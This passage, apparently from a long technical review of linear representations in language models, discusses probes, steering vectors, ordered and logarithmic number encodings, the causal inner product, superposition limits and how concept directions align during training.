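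In the two-number example, a replacement along the classifier's vector produces only 12 percent of the correct change in output, which is the kind of failure Fabien found. But replacements along (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both produce exactly the correct change, so more than one direction can give a perfect result. Fabien later became less enthusiastic about the method because it worked much less well on ordinary web text with swapped names and pronouns. Methods based on the difference of means still worked reasonably well there.

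A probe can also put weight on numbers that don't affect the network's output. If the output in the example depended only on the first number, the −0.8 on the second would be what *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls dead weight, a large weight on a direction whose value has almost no effect on the output. The paper's main finding is that probes without a penalty on large weights favour features of this kind. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) objects to adding any probe's vector to an activation, because probes and displacements are different kinds of mathematical object. It proposes making the change in the probe's own space instead.

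The difference of means can also miss the direction the network uses. If the output depended only on the second number, a step along (1, 0) would change nothing, even though adding the concept moves the activations that way. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) attributes some failures of steering in language models to this kind of mismatch, where the activations contain the concept but the direction that separates activations with it from those without it isn't aligned with the weights that produce the output.

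## Whether activations are ordered from less to more

To test whether the projection on a concept direction rises with the amount of the concept, researchers need inputs for which people have measured or rated that amount, because yes-or-no labels don't record it. Examples are animals by size, people by year of birth, and numbers by value. Researchers have found an ordered direction for many such concepts. The amounts are often unevenly spaced along it, and hardly any of these experiments test whether the activations lie on a straight line.

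### Statistics for order and for spacing

Suppose the activations for the numbers 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 have projections of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on some direction. The Spearman correlation compares only ranks, which match perfectly here, so it is 1, the highest possible value. The Pearson correlation also depends on the sizes of the steps, and it is 0.82. A linear regression that predicts the numbers from the projections has an R² of 0.68. If we replace the numbers with their logarithms, the Pearson correlation and R² both rise to 1.

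A high Spearman correlation is therefore evidence only of order. A high R² is also evidence of even spacing, but only on the scale the researcher chose for the amounts. Neither is evidence of straightness, as the quarter-circle example showed.

### Animals on a line from "small" to "large"

The simplest test uses word vectors. In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (2022), Grand, Blank and colleagues used GloVe vectors of 300 numbers each to test whether a line from "small" to "large" puts animals in order of size. They chose three words for each end of the scale (large, big and huge; small, little and tiny), subtracted each small word's vector from each large word's vector, and averaged the nine differences. The dot product of this average with the vector for "horse" gives the horse's position on the scale. They call this method semantic projection.

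They tested 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by danger or cities by cost. For each combination, 25 people rated the items on a sliding scale. The median Pearson correlation between the projections and the average ratings was 0.47. In the median combination, the projections put 65 percent of pairs in the same order as people did, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Correlations ranged from 0.94 for first names by gender to −0.15 for cities by cost. Disagreement between raters doesn't explain the failures, because the average ratings from two halves of the raters typically had a correlation of 0.94.

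The best result, for first names by gender, is the least informative about order, because most first names are clearly male or clearly female and a vector that only separated the two groups would have a high correlation. Ordering animals by size or danger is a better test, because many animals fall between the extremes.

An earlier version of the work, *Semantic projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018), tested whether the correlations came from a few extreme items, such as whales and mice. For the 31 combinations that had worked, the researchers removed the ten items with the most extreme ratings. The order still extended to the middle of the scale, although the median correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.50 and the share of pairs in the right order from 73 to 66 percent. People also agreed less about the remaining items.

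The same version measured how similar the nine differences for one feature are. The average cosine similarity between one difference and the mean of the other eight was 0.53, or an angle of about 58 degrees. The vector from "small" to "large" and the vector from "tiny" to "huge" are therefore only loosely related, although they are far closer to each other than to the vectors for other features, where the average was 0.095. These word vectors have an ordered direction for size, but a single pair of opposites gives only a rough estimate of it.

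### Adjectives from mild to extreme

Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2020), in *BERT Knows Punta Cana is not just beautiful, it's gorgeous*, looked for a direction in BERT's activations that represents an adjective's strength, whatever quality the adjective describes. BERT is an early language model whose activations for a word depend on the sentence around it. They put "pretty" and "gorgeous" into the same ten sentences, subtracted the activation for "pretty" from the one for "gorgeous" in each, and averaged the results. They did the same for pairs from many other scales and averaged again. They then ranked adjectives from new scales, such as damp, moist and wet, by their cosine similarity to this average.

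The table gives the percentage of pairs in the right order on three collections of scales that people had ranked. The vector for each collection came from one of the other two.

| Collection | Pairs | Strength vector, BERT | Strength vector, word2vec | Rarer word ranked as stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson | 61 | 92 | 79 | 75 |
| Crowd | 330 | 74 | 66 | 61 |
| de Melo | 548 | 65 | 63 | 58 |

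The last column is a control for word rarity. Extreme adjectives tend to be rarer than mild ones, so a vector that represented only rarity would do fairly well. The BERT vector beat this control by 7 to 16 points, although its scores are slightly inflated because they come from BERT's best layer on each collection. The de Melo collection has many ties, which a method based on continuous values can hardly predict. A vector from the single pair "awesome" minus "good" did nearly as well as the BERT vector on the two larger collections, at 71 and 65 percent.

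This is evidence only of order, because people had ranked the adjectives without measuring the distance between them. Each scale also covered only half of the full range, from "good" to "awesome" or from "bad" to "horrible". A vector that ranks "horrible" above "bad" and "awesome" above "good" should have high values at both ends of the full range, so it can't also be the direction from bad to good. In 2013, Kim and de Marneffe found a hint of straightness in word2vec, where the point halfway between "furious" and "happy" is close to "unhappy", but they examined only a small set of word pairs.

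### Dates and places

Unlike ratings of size or beauty, dates and coordinates are exact. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama 2 models news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and works of art. They trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or the date, from the activation at the last token of each name or headline. They also trained probes with a hidden layer of 256 neurons. The table shows the results for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters.

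| Data | R², linear | R², hidden layer | Error, block in training data | Error, block held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the United States | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures, by year of death | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books, by release date | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
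| Headlines, by publication date | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The hidden layer barely improved the predictions. On names outside the training set, the projection predicted year of death with an R² of 0.835, so it closely tracks the spacing of the years as well as their order.

But the spacing may come from the probe rather than the model. If the model had a separate yes-or-no direction for each country and no representation of latitude, a probe could still predict latitude well by weighting each country's direction by that country's latitude. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole blocks of data, such as a country, a century or a decade, when training the probe, then tested it on the missing block. The last two columns show the error for a held-out name, measured as the share of names whose predicted positions are closer to that name's true position than its own prediction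 is. Guessing would give an error of 0.5.

For places, the error more than doubled on the world map and rose by more than half in the United States and New York City. The probes tended to put a country left out of their training data in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. For dates, the error barely changed. A probe trained without anyone who died in a given century placed those people almost as well as a probe trained with them, which is hard to explain if the model only has a label for each century. Gurnee and Tegmark caution that overlapping labels for longer and shorter periods could still produce this result.

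They also found a sign that probes recover order more easily than spacing. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most, without using labels. When probes could use only a few of these directions, the Spearman correlation rose much faster with each added direction than R² did. Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that the model has its own coordinates for space and time, and that a probe needs extra weights to convert them into degrees and years.

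### Birth years and a definition of monotonic representation

A probe that reads dates in the right order doesn't show that the model uses the order. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, tested both. They started from a definition. Write x for the activation of a person or place and q for a quantity that belongs to it, such as a year of birth. The representation of the quantity is monotonic if there is one vector u such that, for any three items with q_h > q_i > q_j,

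$$x_h - x_j = \alpha_{hj}\,u, \qquad x_i - x_j = \alpha_{ij}\,u, \qquad \alpha_{hj} > \alpha_{ij} > 0 .$$

Taken literally, the claim that a concept is a straight line from less to more requires far more than order, because every activation would have to lie on that line. If the concept were birth year, the activations for two people could differ only in birth year. No real layer could meet this requirement. The experiments test two weaker claims, that a linear function of the activations predicts the quantity and that moving the activations along a vector changes the model's answer steadily.

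They found the vectors with partial least squares regression (PLS). Its first component is the direction for which the activations' projections have the largest covariance with the quantity. This is also the direction of the pattern vector that Pahde and colleagues recommend. PLS then removes what the first component accounts for, finds the next component in the same way, and finally regresses the quantity on the projections onto all the components.

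They took 1,000 well-known people or places for each of six properties and used the model's own answer as the quantity, so that its factual errors didn't matter. In Llama 2 13B, seven components predicted birth year with an R² of 0.91. R² was at least 0.79 for the other properties except elevation, where it was 0.43. Prediction failed in controls with shuffled labels or random activations. Across models, two to six components were usually enough to reach 95 percent of the best R².

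Heinzerling and Inui call any such low-dimensional subspace a "direction", even when it has seven dimensions. The regression combines the seven projections into one weighted sum, which is a projection on one vector, so the result is good evidence that the activations are ordered by birth year. It isn't evidence that they move along one line as birth year increases, and the need for several components doesn't prove that the path is curved. In the earlier example with correlated noise, the concept moves the activations along a straight line, but a regression still needs a second component to reach its best weights.

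### Moving along the birth-year vector

To test whether the model uses these vectors, Heinzerling and Inui added multiples of each vector to the activations of 100 new people or places. They used 80 step sizes, within the range that ordinary activations cover along that vector, and asked the model for the quantity each time. The Spearman correlation between the step size and the answer was 0.84 for birth year in Llama 2 13B, 0.88 for elevation and 0.90 for the year a person started work. The correlation was lower for population (0.65) and longitude (0.55).

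Of the six properties, elevation had by far the worst fit but the largest effect, while longitude had a good fit but the smallest effect. How well a probe fits a property therefore poorly predicts how well its vector controls the model's answer.

The correlations also don't measure how far the answers moved. For latitude, the plotted changes extend to hundreds of degrees, although no place has a latitude above 90. A rank correlation counts an impossible answer as a success if it is larger than the one before.

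A vector for one property also changed the answers about others. The average correlation for these side effects was 0.58 in Llama 2 13B and 0.53 in the 7B model. Some side effects reflect real relationships between the properties, since people born later usually die later too. But population and birth year have no obvious link, and changing the activations along the vector for one still changed the answers about the other, with a correlation of 0.76. That is higher than the correlation for the population vector's effect on answers about population.

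Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the properties share a subspace for "small to large", which the model converts into years, metres or people depending on the question. They think this describes the 7B model better, and that the 13B model mixes a shared subspace with separate ones, because the 13B model's average effect on the intended property, which they give as 0.85, is well above its side effects. However, the nine effects they report for that model average 0.74. With that average, the gap between effects and side effects is 0.16, hardly different from the 7B model's 0.13. A shared subspace is therefore still a plausible explanation for both models, so a "birth year" vector may be partly a vector for larger numbers in general.

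### Comparing two birth years

If a model uses an ordered representation to compare things, changing that representation should affect its comparisons. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) asked Llama 3 8B questions such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi. Five partial least squares (PLS) components of the names' activations predicted birth year, death year and latitude with an R² above 0.8. The researchers then added a multiple of the first component to the second name's activation and counted how often the model's answer flipped between yes and no.

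For birth and death years, the answer flipped much more often than it did with a random vector. For latitude, the two flip rates were close. The model compared latitudes correctly only 56 percent of the time, so it may not have been making a real comparison that a vector could disturb. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B gave similar results for birth years.

These flips are weaker evidence of order than they appear. Moving Messi's birth year later should only change the answer towards "yes, Cristiano was born first", but the researchers counted flips in both directions. Their results show that the first component affects the comparison more than a random vector of that kind does, but not that the answers change in the direction expected of an ordered scale. They also acknowledge that they did not explore how much the results depend on the size of the step.

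### Whether number values are linear or logarithmic

Numbers allow the cleanest test of spacing. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave Llama 2 and Mistral models addition questions with numbers of two to ten digits, and trained linear probes to recover the numbers from the activations. The correlations and R² were high at every layer, and probes with a hidden layer did not clearly do better.

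The title has misled later readers. In all their experiments, Zhu and colleagues predicted the base-2 logarithm of the number, because a regression on the numbers themselves would be unstable over such a wide range. Their result supports a logarithmic scale, on which 10, 100 and 1,000 are about equally far apart, but not even spacing of numbers such as 10, 20 and 30 over the full range.

The probes were also imprecise. At every layer, fewer than half of their predictions were within 1 percent of the right number. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the models may also use a stronger nonlinear code, or may not store numbers precisely. But the test is demanding, since an error of 1 percent is only about one part in 2,000 of the range of logarithms. At the first layer the predictions mostly reflected how many digits the number had, and they became more accurate towards the middle of the network.

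Adding the probe's vector for the answer to six consecutive layers of Mistral 7B made the model give a larger sum in up to 73 percent of cases, far more often than the controls did. But the test didn't require larger steps to produce larger sums. When the researchers replaced the activation at one digit of the number 5678, the sum changed only by the difference in that digit's contribution. For example, replacing the 6 with a 9 added 300. So the model seems to work with the input numbers' separate digits as well as their overall magnitude, which fits other evidence that models place digits on circles.

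### One set of activations with two spacings

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) measured order and spacing separately. They sampled numbers near 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, projected the activations onto one direction, and averaged the projections in each group. They measured order with the Spearman correlation. For spacing, they fitted a factor β, the ratio of each gap between neighbouring groups to the gap before it. If the spacing matches the numbers themselves, each gap is ten times the last and β is 10. If it matches their logarithms, the gaps are equal and β is 1. When β is below 1, large numbers are closer together than they would be on a logarithmic scale.

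They did this once with PCA, which finds the direction of greatest variation without using the numbers' values, and once with PLS, which does use the values. As a control, they also applied PCA to random strings of letters about as long as the numbers.

| Model | Order, PCA | β, PCA | Order, PLS | β, PLS | Order, letters, PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 2.62 | 0.45 |
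| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 4.65 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 1.15 | 0.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.88 | 14.87 | 0.89 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.93 | 2.00 | 0.56 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.91 | 1.93 | 0.57 |

The activations are strongly ordered in every case except LLaMA-3.1-8B under PCA. PLS finds a well-ordered direction in the same model, so the direction of greatest variation evidently represents something else.

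The spacing depends heavily on how the researcher chooses the direction. AlQuabeh and colleagues explain that PLS pulls the projections towards the values being predicted. This problem is worse when the values span many powers of ten, because nearly all their variance then comes from the largest group. PLS then finds roughly the vector from all the other numbers to the largest ones, which stretches the last gap. Even so, β is far below 10 in every model except Mistral, where the estimate is very uncertain. Both methods therefore indicate compression in most models, though to different degrees.

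In Pythia and Mistral, much of the apparent number line could be a line for length. Both models ordered letter strings by length nearly as well as they ordered numbers by size, and in Pythia the spacing was also the same, with a β of 0.53.

The order can also disappear for quantities that the model has to recall. With PLS, the Spearman correlation for celebrities' birth years was 0.84 in LLaMA-3.1-8B but 0.03 in the much smaller LLaMA-3.2-1B. For the populations of cities and countries, it was about 0.6 in both models.

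### Distances that grow with the ratio

In the newest test, *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) measured the distances between whole activations, without choosing a direction, to find what those distances depend on. If the spacing is logarithmic, 10 and 20 should be as far apart as 100 and 200, because the ratio is the same. The inputs were 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from a second to a year, and 14 lengths from a metre to 1,000 kilometres.

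In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, logarithmic spacing fitted better than even spacing at all 16 layers tested and for all three kinds of quantity. For numbers in Llama, differences in logarithms explained 83 to 88 percent of the variation in distance between activations at the best layers, compared with 14 to 32 percent for plain differences. Logarithmic spacing also fitted better in Qwen2.5 7B, which Cacioli added later and tested only on numbers, but the fit was looser. The number of digits also affected the distances, but much less than magnitude did. Ordinary nouns of matching frequency showed no such pattern.

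Cacioli presents this as settling a dispute between AlQuabeh and colleagues, who found compression, and Zhu and colleagues, who found linearity. Cacioli argues that a linear probe can fit a smooth logarithmic curve well because the curve is nearly straight. That is true over short ranges, but the two findings hardly conflicted, because the probes were already predicting logarithms.

Distances between whole activations could in principle show whether the path is straight. On a straight line, the distance from 1 to 100 equals the distance from 1 to 10 plus the distance from 10 to 100. But Cacioli's formula for distance allows a constant as well as a term for the ratio between the numbers. If the constant is 1 and each factor of ten adds 1, for example, the two shorter distances are 2 each and the longest is 3, so the points form a triangle. The rank correlations can't show straightness either,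 because the five points on the quarter circle would score a perfect 1. The results are therefore strong evidence for logarithmic spacing, but they don't establish the shape of the path.

The results for durations and lengths are less convincing than those for numbers because the amounts were in mixed units. Activations for different amounts in the same unit were more alike than activations for equal amounts in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes. Seconds, minutes and hours are in order of size, so part of the apparent scale may come from the unit words. When Cacioli asked Llama and Mistral which of two durations or lengths was larger, neither model did better than chance, perhaps because they failed to convert the units.

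For numbers, moving activations had the most effect at different layers from those with the clearest logarithmic spacing. At layer 5 of Llama, moving them along a magnitude vector changed the model's comparisons about four times as much as moving them along random vectors, though only by 2.8 percentage points. At layer 23, where the spacing was closest to logarithmic, the magnitude vector had only 1.2 times the effect of random vectors. Cacioli fitted the vector to 26 numbers in 4,096 dimensions. A regression can always fit so few points perfectly in that many dimensions, so another vector might have had more effect.

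El-Shangiti and colleagues likewise found no effect in the second half of the layers, possibly because the model had already copied the relevant information from the number by then. In Zhu and colleagues' addition task, replacing activations at the number itself changed the answer in layers before the fourteenth, but after the twentieth only the last token of the question mattered. If so, a probe could still read a well-ordered scale at the number after the model had stopped using it.

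## Why training might produce straight directions

Training adjusts a network's weights only to make its outputs more accurate, yet researchers keep finding readable, ordered directions for concepts such as birth year and size, which nobody designed into the network. They have proposed several explanations, which apply to different layers and rest on different assumptions. Most are about concepts that are either present or absent.

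### What the next layer can use

The simplest argument from architecture is that every layer starts by computing weighted sums of the numbers it receives, so it can immediately use any concept that a weighted sum can pick out. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) quote Elhage and colleagues' version of this argument in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. If a layer represents a feature linearly, one neuron in the next layer can respond to it directly, which the model can't do "in a single step" if the representation is nonlinear. In the earlier example with four points at the corners of a square, the network had to use a layer to compute a product before a flat boundary could pick out the concept.

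This argument applies throughout the network because every layer computes weighted sums. But it holds only if later layers use the concept and training finds the arrangement that saves a layer, and nobody has proved either premise in general. Even then, it supports only the conclusion that a weighted sum can read the concept and, if the concept comes in amounts, put those amounts in order. A weighted sum already recovers the amounts on the quarter circle accurately, so the next layer would gain almost nothing from a straight line.

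### Word pairs and the causal inner product

The best-known mathematical treatment concerns the last step of a language model. The model has an output vector u(y) for every token y, and it computes a final activation h(x) from the text x so far. The probability of each possible next token is

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(h(x)\cdot u(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(h(x)\cdot u(y')\big)} .$$

If we divide the probability of "queen" by the probability of "king" and take the logarithm, the sum cancels and leaves

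$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = h(x)\cdot\big(u(\text{queen}) - u(\text{king})\big) .$$

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) used this to connect three meanings of "linear". The paper defines a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as king/queen and man/woman. A concept is linear in the subspace sense if the differences between the output vectors of all such pairs are positive multiples of one vector, r. The equation above then implies that the concept is also linear in the measurement sense. For every pair, the log-odds of the female word over the male word are proportional to h(x) · r, so r works as a linear probe.

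The intervention sense uses another vector, v. Adding v to h(x) makes female words more likely without affecting unrelated concepts. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary freely, as gender and language do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". They prove that v must have a positive dot product with r and a dot product of zero with the counterpart of r for every concept causally separable from gender.

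The vectors r and v can point in different directions. Suppose the output vectors are (0, 0) for "king", (1, 0) for "queen", (1, 1) for "roi" and (2, 1) for "reine". Then r is (1, 0) for male to female and (1, 1) for English to French. Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1, but it also raises those of "roi" over "king" by 1. Adding v = (1, −1) instead has the same effect on gender and none on language.

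To get from r to v, Park and colleagues replace the dot product with another inner product (a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number). A causal inner product is one under which causally separable concepts are always perpendicular. They prove that any such rule converts r into v, provided there are enough causally separable concepts to span the space. To find a specific rule, they assume that one concept's value in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary is uncorrelated with the value of any causally separable concept. This leaves a family of rules, from which they choose the simplest:

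$$\langle r, r' \rangle_C = r^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(u)^{-1}\, r', \qquad v = \mathrm{Cov}(u)^{-1}\, r .$$

Cov(u) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. For the four words above, the formula gives v = (4, −4), which points along (1, −1), as it should. The formula resembles the one for the best classifier's weights, except that it uses an inverse covariance to turn weights for reading into a displacement instead of the reverse.

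Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, including verb forms, translations and capitalisation. For 26 of them, the difference between the words in a pair matched the average difference for the concept's other pairs much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The French-to-Spanish vector separated French and Spanish Wikipedia text, but the gender vector didn't. When they added larger multiples of the gender vector to the model's representation of "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word, and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five.

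These results support the link between reading and steering at the last layer. But the theorems assume that word pairs have parallel differences, so they can't explain why training would make those differences parallel.

The evidence for the inner product is weaker. Park and colleagues showed that most of their concepts are nearly perpendicular under it, but *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that almost everything else is too. In its tests on Gemma 2B, words for joy were nearly perpendicular to sadness, although an opposite should have a negative projection. Made-up categories of unrelated words and output vectors from an untrained model gave the same pattern. The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, or 0.016 in the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-2 7B, and the inverse covariance pushes the vocabulary's vectors further apart.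 The exceptions in Park and colleagues' experiment are more informative, because related concepts, such as different verb forms, had clearly nonzero inner products.

The definition by word pairs also excludes many concepts that people want to find. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that no single token makes "The earth is flat" untrue. Even the pair "king" and "queen" is ambiguous, since the words also differ in their first letter and in their rank in a deck of cards. They instead take the differences between activations for contrasting prompts, at any layer, then scale and add them. This extends the method to truthfulness, but they assume rather than derive that the differences scatter around one direction.

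### Softmax and gradient descent

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) tried to explain why word pairs become parallel. They simplify language by assuming that a set of yes-or-no concepts determines the next word. The text so far fixes some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. The language model learns a vector for each text and each word, and combines them with the softmax formula above.

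Their first argument uses texts that leave gender open. Suppose the model gives the same log-odds for "queen" over "king" after every such text, and gives those same log-odds for "woman" over "man". Then the difference between the output vectors for "queen" and "king" has the same dot product with each text's vector as the difference for "woman" and "man", so the two differences must be identical within the space those text vectors span. This assumption holds if all the concepts are independent, but it is unrealistic for ordinary language. "The nurse is a" and "The plumber is a" both leave gender open, but a model trained on ordinary text will probably give different odds after each.

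The second argument uses texts that fix the gender, and it doesn't need equal odds. In the simplified model, a male word never follows a female text. Softmax can't output a probability of exactly zero, so training keeps increasing the dot product of "queen" minus "king" with the female text's vector, and keeps making its dot product with the male text's vector more negative. This amounts to training a classifier whose weights are the difference between the words and whose examples are the two texts. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent, the usual training method, turns such weights towards the direction that separates the examples by the widest margin. The difference "woman" minus "man" has to separate the same two texts, so it turns towards the same direction.

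Suppose the female text has the vector (1, 0) and the male text has (0, −1). Suppose also that the king–queen difference starts at (1, 0), perpendicular to the man–woman difference at (0, 1). With the exponential loss that Jiang and colleagues use and a learning rate of 1, the differences reach about (2.54, 2.40) and (2.40, 2.54) after ten units of training time. Their cosine similarity is then 0.998, and both are approaching the direction (1, 1).

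Jiang and colleagues prove this result for the case where the texts' vectors stay fixed. If training also changes those vectors, and all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, the word differences also align with the difference between the two texts. The vectors for reading and for steering then point the same way, even under the ordinary dot product. But the proofs cover only one part of next-word prediction, with texts that fix a single concept. In an illustration with three concepts, the direction for one concept still depended on the value of another after training on too few kinds of text.

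In simulations with three to seven concepts, average cosine similarities were between 0.97 and 1. The structure and probabilities of the simulated language were random, so the alignment did not depend on a special choice of either. In LLaMA-2, differences between French and Spanish sentences matched the output vectors for related translation concepts better than those for unrelated concepts, but the similarities were much lower than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues consider this strong support for the theory, but it is weak evidence for their particular mechanism, because any process that gives translation a roughly consistent direction would produce the same ranking.

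### How many directions fit in one layer

If a model gives every concept its own direction and those directions have to be perpendicular, a layer with 4,096 numbers can hold only 4,096 concepts. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks store many more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. They call this superposition.

Garg and colleagues calculated the limits of this. They start from the weighted sum of feature vectors that Elhage and colleagues proposed, and require a separate linear probe to recover each feature's amount to within a tolerance ε. Every other active feature shifts the probe's reading by that feature's amount times the dot product of its vector with the probe. If at most k features are active at once, with amounts between −1 and 1, keeping each of these dot products below ε/k in absolute value is enough, because the shifts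 then add up to less than ε. Random vectors meet this condition if there are enough dimensions.

The number of dimensions sufficient for m features grows as k² log m. No arrangement can do much better, because the number required grows at least as fast as (k²/log k) log(m/k). If the features can be read nonlinearly, earlier results in signal processing show that about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. The table evaluates the three expressions with natural logarithms and without their constants, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

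| Features m | Active at once k | Enough for linear probes | Necessary for linear probes | Enough for nonlinear reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 1,400 | 500 | 120 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 2,100 | 800 | 180 |
| 1 million | 100 | 138,000 | 20,000 | 920 |

Storing a thousand times as many features requires only one and a half times as many dimensions in the first column of results, but having ten times as many features active at once requires a hundred times as many dimensions. The number of dimensions needed therefore grows slowly with the number of features stored and much faster with the number active at once.

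With the omitted constants from the proof included, a million features with ten active need about 26,000 dimensions for a tolerance of 0.5 and a 99 percent chance that random vectors work. That is more than six times the 4,096 dimensions in LLaMA-2 7B. But this guarantee covers the worst case, where all the disturbances push a reading the same way. If they are as likely to be positive as negative, ten active features typically disturb a reading by only about √(10/4,096), or 0.05, in a layer with 4,096 dimensions.

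The result holds for any single layer. It removes the objection that a network doesn't have room for a direction for every concept, but it doesn't show that training finds such an arrangement, because it assumes the weighted sum. It also slightly weakens the architectural argument, because linear coding saves the next layer a step but uses more dimensions than a code that must be read nonlinearly. A shortage of dimensions may explain why the small recurrent networks described earlier stored symbols by size.

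Garg and colleagues also prove that a feature's probe can be almost perpendicular to the vector that represents it, if both vectors are long enough. The probe only has to be nearly perpendicular to the vectors of other features.

### How directions align during training

The proofs by Jiang and colleagues describe where training ends up if it continues forever. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) solves a simple case for the whole course of training. The case has two yes-or-no concepts, shape and colour, which give four classes: red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. Subtracting the centroid for red circles from the centroid for red squares gives the shape direction for red objects, and the same subtraction with the blue classes gives the shape direction for blue objects. The alignment, α, is the cosine similarity between these two directions.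 When α is 1, shape is linear in the strict sense that Park and Jiang use.

Suppose the change from circle to square shifts the activation by (1, 0.5) for red objects and (1, −0.5) for blue ones. The first number is the part that both colours share, and the second is an interaction, whose sign depends on the colour. Let ν be the squared size of the interaction divided by that of the shared part, here 0.25. If the two parts are perpendicular, then

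$$\alpha = \frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu} ,$$

which gives 0.6, or an angle of 53 degrees. The alignment affects whether a probe works in a new context. If a perfectly aligned probe trained on red objects would get 2 percent of blue ones wrong, one with an alignment of 0.6 would get about 11 percent wrong.

For a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, Yang and colleagues found an exact formula for the alignment at the end of training:

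$$\alpha_{\text{end}} = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_{\text{in}}\,\nu_{\text{out}}}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_{\text{in}}\,\nu_{\text{out}}}} .$$

Here ν_in and ν_out are the values of ν for the raw inputs and the target outputs. If the targets are separate labels for shape and colour, they contain no interaction and the alignment is perfect. With ν_in = 0.5 and ν_out = 0.08, the alignment is 0.67. Yang and colleagues note that the interaction in the targets may not be negligible in next-word prediction. Unlike the earlier proofs, the formula therefore allows for the imperfect alignment found in real models.

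If the combined alignment of the inputs and targets is positive, the network's alignment rises above its final value during training and then falls back. The smaller the initial weights, the closer the alignment comes to 1 and the longer it stays there, so a network may still look perfectly aligned when people stop training it, even if its final value would be low. Extra layers increase the alignment if the targets are more aligned than the inputs. In the last example, a network with six hidden layers instead of one would reach 0.81 in its final hidden layer.

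The exact solution assumes that the output weights are always the best possible for the current hidden layer and that the data have a convenient symmetry. The main predictions about initial weights and depth still held in small image classifiers that violated these assumptions.

Nonlinearities tend to weaken alignment. Yang and colleagues prove that in very wide networks with one hidden layer, two common types either weaken alignment or leave it unchanged. To test this in real models, they removed the nonlinearity from the block just before the layer they were measuring. In the image model DINOv3, alignment for shape improved or stayed the same at every layer. In the final layer of the language model Gemma 4 E2B, alignment improved for all 18 translation concepts they tried. But the average accuracy of probes on new words rose by only about one percentage point, so the effect, though consistent,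 matters little in practice.

### From the last layer to the middle ones

The proofs by Park and Jiang use the softmax formula, which applies only to the last layer's activations. Lee and colleagues object that researchers often cite these proofs to justify linear methods at other layers. In the experiments they review, probing and steering for sentiment work best in the middle layers and less well towards the end, as does steering away from toxic language. Probes for dates and places stop improving about halfway through the network.

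Yang and colleagues' theory covers earlier layers and predicts that alignment keeps increasing towards the output whenever the targets are more aligned than the inputs. This happened in DINOv3, but the language-model results don't fit as well, perhaps because the targets in the theory depend only on the concepts themselves. The last layers of a language model have to predict a specific next word, and the sentiment of a film review often matters little to that prediction.

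Training data also affect which linear structure appears. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied factual relations, such as the one from a country to its capital. For each relation, they used eight examples to estimate one linear map, a matrix plus an offset, from the subject's activation in a middle layer to the last-layer activation that the model uses to name the answer. They then used the map to edit the subject's activation, for example to make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, and counted how often the edit worked.

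The success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often the relation's subjects and answers appeared together in the training text. On average, edits worked more than 90 percent of the time once the pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo 1B. These thresholds held even early in training. Some rarer relations also had good linear maps, so high frequency isn't strictly required.

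OLMo 7B named a star's constellation correctly 84 percent of the time without a good linear map. The edits worked only 44 percent of the time, and the average star and constellation had appeared together just 21 times. The model evidently recalls some facts in a way this method can't capture. The general pattern fits Jiang and colleagues' assumption that the model has learned the relevant probabilities well, but frequent relations may differ from rare ones in other ways too. A linear map between two layers is also a looser structure than one direction for a concept, because a matrix can move different subjects in different directions.

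### Probabilities and amounts

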